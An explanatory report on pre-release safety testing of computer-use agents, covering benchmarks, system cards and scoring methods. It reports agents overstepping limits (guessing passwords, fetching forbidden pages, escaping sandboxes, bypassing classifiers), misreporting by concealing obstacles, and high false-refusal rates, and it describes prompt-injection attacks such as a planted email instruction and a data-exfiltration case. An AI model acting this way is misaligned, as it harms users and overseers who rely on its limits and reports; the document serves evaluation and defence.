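# Safety tests for operating-system misuse by computer-use agents before release

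## What computer-use agents do and what counts as misuse

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer. It reads the screen or the computer's text output and responds with clicks, keystrokes or commands. A language model of the kind used in chatbots selects these actions. Software called a harness connects the model to its tools and runs it step by step. People use these agents to fill in forms, sort files, write code and clear inboxes.

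An agent's mistake can have an immediate effect, such as deleting a folder, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it. Developers and outside testers therefore run pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model or product before its release to users. They check whether the agent will carry out harmful requests, obey instructions that a stranger has planted in what it reads, or do damage during ordinary work.

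Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a computer-use feature in October 2024. OpenAI released Operator as a research preview for a limited group of users on January 23, 2025. Operator worked in a browser, and OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists ordering groceries, booking reservations and buying event tickets as typical jobs. Later agents moved from the browser to the desktop. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from the research group XLANG Lab, names Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as systems that manage files, run code and operate desktop applications for users.

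### The working loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the totals from a spreadsheet into an email. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the request and a record of the steps so far. The model chooses an action, such as double-clicking a point on the screen. The harness performs the double click and takes another screenshot, which shows whether the spreadsheet opened, and the model then chooses the next action.

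*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes this loop in OSWorld, a public set of test tasks on a full desktop inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on another computer). The agent can move the mouse, click, scroll, press keys and manage windows. It may receive an accessibility tree, which is a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, in addition to the screenshot. A run ends when the task is complete, something crashes, or the agent reaches a fixed step limit.

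On a command line, the loop is the same, but the agent observes text instead of screenshots. It writes a command, the system runs it, and the agent reads the output. Many set-ups combine the command line with a graphical desktop. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, the agent clicks and types on an Ubuntu desktop and also runs shell commands on the same machine to inspect files and execute scripts.

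The number of turns through the loop varies widely. Tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 steps. In the newer and longer OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 318 tool calls per task.

Two features of the loop matter for safety. First, everything the agent reads arrives by the same route. A stranger's email appears in the same screenshot as the toolbar and the user's own notes, and the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. Second, each step starts from the state the last one left, so a wrong click at step 40 can affect the next two hundred steps. The computer can also change while the agent works. *OSWorld 2.0* builds this into its tasks by sending new emails or chat messages halfway through, some of which change what the user needs.

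### What access to the operating system adds

A chatbot without tools produces text. A browser-only agent can do whatever websites allow a logged-in user to do, which already includes spending money and sending mail. Access to the operating system adds the rest of the machine:

- files on the disk, including records about people who have never heard of the agent
- saved credentials, such as browser passwords and the keys that let a program use an online service in its owner's name
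- settings, among them the ones that protect the computer
- installed programs, with whatever accounts they have open
- a command line, where one short instruction can change thousands of files without opening a window.

An agent can use one of these kinds of access to reach another. The software developer Simon Willison gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and asked it to find the cause. He walked away, and when he came back he saw the agent open a window in his regular Firefox browser and navigate to the dialog in question. Nothing bad happened, but he had asked it to look through some code and had not told it to use a browser.

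How much of this access an agent can exploit also depends on the tools in its harness. Before release, OpenAI tested Operator on a macOS desktop with a set of small tasks, one of which was to find a service key somewhere in the file system. Operator never found it, while GPT-4o, the model it was based on, succeeded 32% of the time. OpenAI attributed Operator's weakness at terminal and coding tasks to its reliance on vision. It would read a long random string off the screen instead of copying it, and get characters wrong. An agent with a command line doesn't have this problem, so a reassuring result from a screenshot-only test is poor evidence about what the same model could do with a shell.

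### Three sources of harm

Operating-system misuse means harmful or prohibited use of a computer's files, applications, settings, accounts or command line through an agent, whoever causes it. This is broader than the everyday sense of "misuse", which suggests a user with bad intentions. It also includes actions that a developer forbids even though they are not crimes. For example, OpenAI barred Operator from buying and selling stocks, which users may lawfully do themselves.

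It is rarely possible to tell from an action alone whether it is misuse. Operator's system card shows the agent preparing to delete every email under a label, at the user's request and after asking for confirmation. The same card lists among the agent's errors a bulk removal of email labels that the user had not wanted.

It helps to sort cases by where the harm starts. OpenAI did this for Operator by asking whether the user, the website or the model might be "misaligned". The academic benchmark *OS-Harm* divides its tasks in much the same way. The example of a small letting agency can illustrate all three. The agency has given an agent access to its inbox and to a folder of tenants' records, including passport scans and bank details.

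**Deliberate misuse** occurs when a user knowingly asks for something harmful. The agent should decline, for example, if an employee tells it to collect every tenant's date of birth and account number and email the list to a buyer.

In an **indirect prompt injection**, a third party plants an instruction in content the agent reads. Suppose the employee is honest this time and asks the agent to reply to the morning's mail. One message seems to come from a plumber, but below the signature is an instruction for any AI assistant to attach the tenant folder to its reply. The agent should ignore that instruction and still answer the plumber, because if it abandoned the whole job, a stranger could stop it from answering any mail just by sending an email.

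**Unintended harm** can occur without an attacker. For example, the employee asks the agent to send one tenant a copy of her lease, and the agent attaches the entire folder or picks the wrong name from the address book. When OpenAI ran Operator without mitigations on 100 everyday prompts, it counted 13 errors, including one email sent to the wrong recipient.

All three versions can leave the computer in the same state, with tenants' records in an outsider's mailbox, so inspecting the sent folder would not distinguish them. Each version calls for different behaviour from the agent and therefore needs its own test. Success on one test is weak evidence about the others, since a model that refuses every dishonest employee may still mistake the plumber's paragraph for an order.

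Besides making mistakes, an agent can cause unintended harm by going too far in trying to finish a job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model inside the company occasionally caught it trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, and the user had asked for nothing improper. Even at that low rate, there are still cases to worry about if an agent runs millions of times.

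The categories overlap somewhat. Operator's card introduces prompt injection as a kind of model mistake, which makes some sense because the attacker writes the paragraph but the agent fails to distinguish it from its user's words. Deliberate misuse can also be presented as authorized. The dishonest employee might add that the tenants have all consented, which the agent cannot check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Test writers have to decide in advance which such claims a careful agent should believe.

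### The basic measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent declines. Operator refused 97% of the tasks in OpenAI's internal set of harmful agent tasks, such as buying illicit goods. An agent that declined everything would score 100% and be useless, so testers also count false refusals, where the agent declines a permitted request. On OpenAI's standard chat test, Operator declined 45% of permitted requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had tuned Operator to be especially cautious for its first release.

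For planted instructions, testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the harmful action. This rate can be counted per attempt or per scenario. Suppose testers try 10 versions of an attack in each of 20 scenarios. In 10 scenarios one version works, and in the other 10 none do. The success rate is 10 out of 200 (5%) per attempt, but 10 out of 20 (50%) per scenario. The per-scenario rate is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the per-attempt rate to one who gets only one attempt.

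Safeguards are protections outside the model. For Operator, OpenAI blocked certain websites, had the agent ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email, and paused it on sensitive sites whenever the user stopped watching. Another common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or outputs and stops the ones it flags. Products built on the same model can have different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Fable is on general release with extra safeguards, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. A test result for one may not hold for the other, and Anthropic marks which of the two it evaluated. Anthropic also acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests.

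Developers publish most of these figures in system cards, the documents they release with models to report tests, safeguards and the reasons for release. These cards have grown long; the one for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages. Its agentic safety section, which covers malicious use of agents and prompt injection, is about ten pages.

### What current agents can do

The best agents now succeed at most short desktop tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 on the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications, take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its graders assess an average of 27 checkpoints per task and report two scores. Full completion is the percentage of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, according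 to the research organisation Epoch AI. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that an agent passes. The newest results come from Steel.dev's list, as of late November 2026.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
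| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the offline subset of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | the benchmark's authors |

The rows do not support a strict ranking, because the runs differ in tasks, grading and settings, and developers reported several of the results for their own models. Roughly, though, they suggest that agents get through most of a long job but finish it less than half the time. The list omits two later models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

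Full completion is the better guide to usefulness, but the partial score deserves at least as much attention for judging danger, because an agent can send the tenants' folder at step 50 and fail the task at step 300. The reasons for failure matter too. In the runs that *OSWorld 2.0* analyses, from models up to Claude Opus 4.8, the agents lost track of constraints the user had stated, missed messages that arrived midway, and guessed when they could have asked. Clicking and coding were seldom the problem. The agents spent under 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own errors.

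## Who runs the tests and how they bear on the release decision

Large AI developers run most of the tests of their own agents and decide for themselves what the results mean for a release. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, had several outside organisations run others, and published the results when it released the model on July 24, 2026.

### One release from training to publication

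Anthropic saves copies of a model, called snapshots, at various points in training. It also makes a "helpful-only" version, which gets less training in refusing harmful requests, so that testers can find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Unless otherwise noted in the system card, the published results come from the final snapshot.

Anthropic begins testing on earlier snapshots of a model. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, it evaluates several snapshots and bases its decision on the results for the version it intends to release and the trend across the earlier ones. The evidence includes automated tests, assessments by outside experts and uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic sometimes skips the most laborious of these evaluations if the model is no more capable than those already released.

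Evidence also comes from ordinary work inside the company. Staff and some outside pilot users used snapshots of Opus 5 before the release, and Anthropic monitored the internal traffic. This revealed behaviour that a list of harmful requests would not have uncovered. During one evaluation, an intermediate snapshot was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A near-final snapshot fetched a web page with a command-line tool although its instructions forbade this, and did not tell the user. Anthropic also had Claude models summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training, looking for surprising behaviour, and then read roughly 400 transcripts in full. A person checked the notable claims.

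Anthropic used largely the same agent tests as for its two previous releases, which makes the results easier to compare. It ran most of them with the protections outside the model switched off.

| Test of Opus 5 | Version of the model | Protections outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to Claude Code | Final | Off |
| Harmful requests on a desktop, with mouse or command line | Final | Off |
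| Running a covert influence campaign | Helpful-only | Not specified |
| Planted instructions from a shared benchmark | Final | Off |
| Planted instructions in coding and desktop work | Final | Off, then on |
| Planted instructions in a browser | Final | Off, then on |

Testing with the protections off shows how the model itself behaves, which matters because classifiers can fail and products differ in their protections. Results with the protections on are closer to what a user would experience. For harmful desktop requests, Anthropic published only the result with protections off, where the model declined about 94% of the tasks. A finished product might decline more, but the card gives no figure for it.

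The wider assessment of the model's behavior also focused more on the model itself, run in various harnesses, than on products such as Claude Code or Claude Cowork. This distinction can matter. For example, when certain classifiers block a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 was the worse-behaved model. It still judged the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

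Before publishing the card, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the chapter on Opus 5's conduct to Claude Mythos 5, another of its models, which had access to many of the company's internal Slack channels. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was honest, but that it did not discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other agents and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them. Anthropic revised the chapter and published the review. The review is a weak substitute for an outside audit because Anthropic also made the reviewer, although Mythos 5 had access to records that outsiders rarely see.

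Some test results were not public on release day. In earlier cards, Anthropic had reported on a live bug bounty in which outsiders attacked its newest model. For Opus 5, it was still setting up the bounty at release and promised to add the results later. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added prompt-injection results to GPT-5.6's card on August 3, when the model was already publicly available. OpenAI may have had the results earlier, but nobody outside the company could assess them at launch.

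### How a result affects the decision

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for catastrophic risks, which describes dangerous levels of capability and ties protections to them. A model crosses one threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, if it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 could do this, so it assumed that the model could. It concluded that Opus 5 fell short of the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic released the model with the protections tied to the first threshold, including real-time classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model's weights.

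OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework similarly to GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In one internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released both models with tighter default limits on risky security requests, and acknowledged that this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

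Even numerical thresholds leave a lot of room for judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, defined as a doubling of the pace of progress. He cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling is well within the range. By his account, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. He also found no clear answer to what biology or cybersecurity results would have changed Anthropic's mind.

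To test for malicious computer use, Anthropic checks whether an agent refuses tasks that Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits, such as surveillance or large-scale abuse of online services. It reports the results in a chapter on agentic safety, separately from the evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chapter gives no refusal rate or attack success rate at which Anthropic would delay a release. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are not known to publish such thresholds for this kind of test either.

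Developers tend to compare a new model with the previous one. Anthropic concluded that, overall, Opus 5 did at least as well as Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer can release a model even if it does worse on these tests than its predecessor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 after finding that it refused malicious requests in Claude Code and computer-use settings less often than any other model evaluated. It was also the most willing to help with permitted security tasks, and Anthropic had tested it without the protections it applies in production. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which it reported gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Mowshowitz noticed that results on ordinary harmful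 requests had slipped further with Mythos 5.2. He found it odd that Anthropic had allowed this, but the scores were still high enough not to worry him.

These releases may well have been reasonable, because classifiers can catch some of what a more permissive model lets through, and security staff benefit from a model that refuses them less often. But without a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the developer checked a decline in test performance against some limit or just accepted it.

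A poor result can also lead to changes in the model. Early tests showed OpenAI that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak (talk out of their rules) than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse, according to a passage from the company that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Changing a model can require new tests. When OpenAI put a newer model inside Operator, it reran its test of whether the agent asks for confirmation before important steps, and the confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94%. It also reviewed nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data.

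### A release that internal tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public the following month. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. An agent with this fault might search a whole disk after a user asked it to tidy one folder. The fault concerns unintended harm more than willingness to help criminals, so measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests would not have revealed it.

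The case shows that an unfavourable internal result can stop a flagship product when the company chooses to act on it, but not how bad a result must be to do so. GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model in the same series, went on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks after the reports. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct, especially those involving agentic work, but was more likely to leave out obstacles when reporting on its work. Because this comparison is with the older released model, it doesn't show how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or how much OpenAI had to change.

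### What the five developers report

Anthropic added more agent tests in its November card. For Mythos 5.2, it built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test computer). Most of the scenarios were impossible to solve without breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Another new test checks whether the model will publish harmful content to the public registries where programmers download code.

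OpenAI gives more space to whether an agent respects limits. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, has sections on harmful requests to agents, prompt injection, obeying warnings, and conduct in realistic work environments. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on traffic from its staff's coding agents. According to Tenten, a site for software developers, OpenAI ran its internal computer-use safety evaluation both with and without Auto-Review, one of its safeguards.

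Coverage varies by system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update for two smaller models, covers prompt injection and obedience to restrictions but has no separate section on harmful requests to agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which agents conceal obstacles they ran into.

The evidence for the other three developers is thinner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a tool that controls a browser and reports its performance on web tasks, which measures ability. Google has since released a series of Gemini 4 models, including three in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups safety tests under malicious use and loss of control, and reports separate assessments of dangerous capabilities, including in cybersecurity.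 The earlier *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), also from xAI, lists unlawful hacking among the crimes covered by its refusal test. Such a test measures willingness to assist with hacking and does not necessarily test an agent at work on a computer. One relevant result for Meta's Muse Spark comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which included the model in its comparison on the shared prompt-injection benchmark.

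| Developer and models | Relevant tests | Where the agent works | Protections outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 | Harmful requests, planted instructions, sandbox escape | Claude Code, desktop, browser, weakened sandbox | Off for harmful requests; for Opus 5, both off and on in most tests of planted instructions |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.2 | Harmful requests to agents (Astra), planted instructions, obeying restrictions, honest reporting | Browser, professional computer environments, coding agent | Computer-use test with and without Auto-Review, according to Tenten |
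| Google: Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Ability at web tasks; misuse tests not established | Browser | Not established |
| Meta: Muse Spark | Planted instructions, reported by Anthropic; Meta's own tests not established | Coding, desktop and tool use | Whatever the public version includes |
| xAI: Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.20 | Refusal of serious crimes, including hacking; loss of control | Not established | Not established |

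A developer may have run a test marked "Not established" and reported it elsewhere. The table also doesn't support a ranking by safety, because a company that publishes an embarrassing figure may have tested more carefully than one that publishes none. Conditions differed even on the shared benchmark. Anthropic ran its own models without extra protections and its competitors' models through their public interfaces, where such protections may have been active. If anything, this difference should have favoured the competitors.

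### What outside testers contribute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gets access to some models before release. It tested Opus 5's conduct and its ability to break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. For GPT-6 Astra, it examined conduct and monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour. The institute and two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, contributed to the assessment of GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it could exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software but did not solve the 15 hardest challenges.

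A drawback of early access is that the version outsiders test may differ from the one customers get. METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. Some of the evidence in METR's report came from Anthropic, including the claim that the model solved most of an internal set of month-long research tasks. Mowshowitz's impression was that METR had not been able to run many tests of its own. An outside opinion like this is still worth having, but it depends partly on trusting the developer's figures.

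The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also a government body, helped to build the shared prompt-injection benchmark with the UK institute, several developers and Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Gray Swan also supplies Anthropic with Shade, an automated attacker for testing agents, and runs private evaluations for AI companies. It organises public contests in which people try to break models, with a community of more than 23,000 participants.

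On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026) published the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks, one of which covers indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan states that it pays for these tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It needs such a policy because it also works for some of the developers whose models it scores. The tracker already included Fable 5.2, which had been released about three weeks earlier. The results came too late to inform that release, but customers can use them sooner than they could use most academic work.

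Academic groups usually build public benchmarks, such as *OS-Harm* and *OSWorld 2.0*, and run them on models that are already publicly available. The results come too late to affect the release of those models, but developers can run the same benchmarks on their next ones, as Anthropic did when it included OSWorld 2.0 in the Opus 5 card. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Anthropic reports that Claude models have reached the top of most public tests for prompt injection, and it stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because successive models all scored near the maximum.

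Independent security researchers can find faults in a product as a whole, not just in its model. VentureBeat describes an attack by the firm PromptArmor in which a planted instruction made Claude send private data through Anthropic's own API address, which the sandbox allowed. The attack worked with both a small Claude model and Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable. Testing only the model's answers could easily have missed the permitted address.

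### What laws and agreements require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An agent test could provide evidence about cyber offence or loss of control, but neither document requires a particular refusal rate for harmful desktop tasks.

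California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. Harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that emailed a letting agency's passport scans to a stranger would seriously harm the tenants, but the harm would fall far below that threshold. Anthropic handles its duties under the California and EU rules in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers systemic risks.

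New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like the California law, it targets severe harm and does not prescribe a test for computer-use agents.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026 with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask to see how an agent behaved on a test desktop, but those commitments do not include a score that the agent must reach before release.

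## Building a test desktop and scoring what the agent does

Testing an agent on a desktop requires a computer that starts every run in the same condition and a way to determine what the agent did to it. Many researchers use the computer setup from OSWorld, a public set of desktop tasks. Scoring is harder because a run can end without harm for several reasons, only some of which suggest that the agent is safe.

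### How OSWorld runs a task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and another 43 for Windows. Each task runs in a virtual machine, so any damage to the system affects only a simulated computer. The tester restores the machine from a snapshot, a stored copy of its complete state at one moment, so that a file one agent deleted is not missing for the next agent.

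Every task has a file with three main parts: the instruction for the agent, the steps that create the starting state, and the code that checks the result. The set-up steps download documents, open programs and arrange windows, so the agent starts in the middle of someone's work, as a human helper often would. Saving separate full snapshots would have taken gigabytes per task, so the tasks share snapshots and the set-up steps supply the differences.

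The agent works from screenshots, an accessibility tree or both, and writes each click or keystroke as a short piece of Python code. It can also output WAIT, DONE or FAIL, which marks the task as impossible. In the original experiments, runs lasted at most 15 steps.

When the agent stops, OSWorld saves any open work, copies the relevant files out of the virtual machine and runs the checking code. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the code fetches the browser's cookie data and checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent earns credit on an impossible task by saying so. The team wrote 134 different checking functions. Some answers change from day to day, such as a paper's citation count, so the code for those tasks looks up the current value when it scores them.

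In 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. Opus 5 later scored 83.4%. That increase matters for safety testing as well as for usefulness, because an agent that completes only one task in eight will also fail at most harmful tasks, and early safety testers could easily mistake its lack of skill for caution.

This set-up needs only a few additions to become a safety test. For the letting agency, the set-up steps would create a folder of made-up tenant records and an inbox containing the plumber's message. One check would look for a reply to the plumber, and another would search the sent mail for tenants' files. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) pairs checks this way, keeping OSWorld's success test and adding safety tests.

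### A safety benchmark built on OSWorld

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) extended OSWorld's design to 492 risky tasks. It added two parts to the task file. One can launch a threat, such as a pop-up or a phishing email, while the agent is working. The other checks at each step whether the agent has triggered the risk.

The danger comes from the environment in 254 of the tasks and from the user's instruction in the other 238. The user tasks include deliberate misuse, such as asking the agent to post misinformation, and carelessness, such as asking it to upload a project to a public site without noticing the private keys inside. The environmental tasks are mostly scams. The 50 tasks with "induced text", where words on the screen mislead the agent, come closest to indirect prompt injection. Unintended harm has no category of its own, though some of the careless requests are similar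 to it.

The benchmark scores completion and intention separately. For completion, code checks for a specific event, such as a click in a certain area, a harmful file in the download folder or a dangerous command in the terminal. For intention, GPT-4o judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent intended the risky action. A run is scored as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe.

Yang and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families. The table shows averages across all ten.

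| Type of task | Tasks | Risky intention | Risk completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: phishing websites | 56 | 99.2% | 83.7% |
| Environment: misleading text on screen | 50 | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| Environment: pop-ups and advertisements | 50 | 90.3% | 57.2% |
| Environment: phishing emails | 32 | 95.8% | 41.0% |
| Environment: "prove you are human" checks | 33 | 74.6% | 37.5% |
| Environment: fake account log-ins | 33 | 84.9% | 20.5% |
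| User: web | 42 | 95.7% | 86.6% |
| User: operating-system commands | 30 | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| User: code | 41 | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| User: office documents | 22 | 71.6% | 54.4% |
| User: images, audio and video | 50 | 87.2% | 50.4% |
| User: file handling | 23 | 41.1% | 33.3% |
| User: social media | 30 | 87.7% | 21.5% |
| All tasks | 492 | 84.9% | 59.6% |

These scores are out of date. The models tested include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all several generations old. The rates also don't estimate what an ordinary user would experience, because the team favoured tasks that often triggered the risk in trial runs. They also made some risks easier to trigger because agents at the time were so poor at using a computer.

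On social media tasks, agents usually set out to do what the user asked but usually failed. GPT-4.1 showed a risky intention in all the image, audio and video tasks but completed only 12% of them, so a test that recorded only completed harm would have made it look fairly safe.

Agents can also cause harm without intending it. They often tried to close a pop-up, missed the small X and clicked the advertisement. The code correctly recorded the click, but the cause was poor aim. On office tasks, the judge found a risky intention in 71.9% of GPT-4o's runs, while the code found completed harm in 90.5%. An agent is unlikely to write a fraudulent document by accident, so the judge probably missed some risky intentions. GPT-4o was also judging its own runs here.

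Yang and colleagues state that 64.59% of cases with a risky intention ended without completion, a figure that doesn't fit the rest of the paper. If it applied to all the runs, overall completion could be no higher than about 45%, even if every run without a risky intention had ended in harm. The figure may refer to only some of the runs.

### Checking the computer or reading the record

Most of RiOSWorld's completion checks are state-based, meaning that they inspect the computer to see what has changed. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such checks throughout its benchmark, CUAHarm. In one task, the agent is told to disable the firewall, and the checking code then queries the operating system to see whether the firewall is active. In another, the agent has to replace the file-listing command with a tampered version. The code runs the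 command and checks for a phrase that only the tampered version prints.

A check like this doesn't depend on what the agent reports. If the agent says it refused but the firewall is off, the run still counts as harmful. But some harms, such as reading out a tenant's bank details, may leave no changed files to inspect. CUAHarm gets around this in its information-gathering tasks by having the agent write its answer to a text file.

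Whoever writes the code also has to anticipate the form that the harm will take. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, call checks written in code "precise but brittle" because each task needs its own and an unexpected violation can go undetected. If the code looks for tenants' records in the sent mail, it will miss an agent that puts them in a shared online folder.

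A model judge can handle more variety. It reads the record of a run, which may include screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, and gives a verdict. According to Ding and colleagues, *OS-Harm* uses this kind of judge. Their own benchmark uses code to score 50 pop-up tasks, where the position of a click determines the result, and a GPT-4o judge to score the other 250. For each of those 250 tasks, an expert described which actions would count as harm, and the judge compares the run with that description.

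They checked the judge against human experts on all 250 tasks for two agents. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for the other. These scores are high, but the judgments were fairly easy because only a concrete harmful outcome counted as unsafe. An agent that opened a phishing site without entering anything, for example, counted as safe.

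Judges do much worse with less guidance. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested two older judges on ordinary web tasks. WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and WebJudge passed at least 22%. The researchers' own judge passed between 1% and 8%. It writes its marking criteria before it receives the run, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did, and then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also checks separately for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

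That study measured success more than safety, but scoring safety also requires finding the right screenshot. In a run of 300 steps, the only sign of a leak may be one screen that appears for a moment. A judge will miss it if given only the last few screens, and may overlook it if given every screen at once.

Even a model judge with the full record can miss a violation that simple code would catch. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compares a single model judge with a combination of fixed rules and a judge, on more than 2,000 runs by five models. The single judge had the whole transcript, including every tool call, and the grader's source code, but it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combination found. When given the full logs as well, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The rules only had to match the details of a tool call, while the judge sometimes excused the agent's behaviour.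 The sample of 27 violations is small, though blinded human reviewers supported the finding. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) describes similar disagreements, in which the judge passed a run but the rules detected a leaked document.

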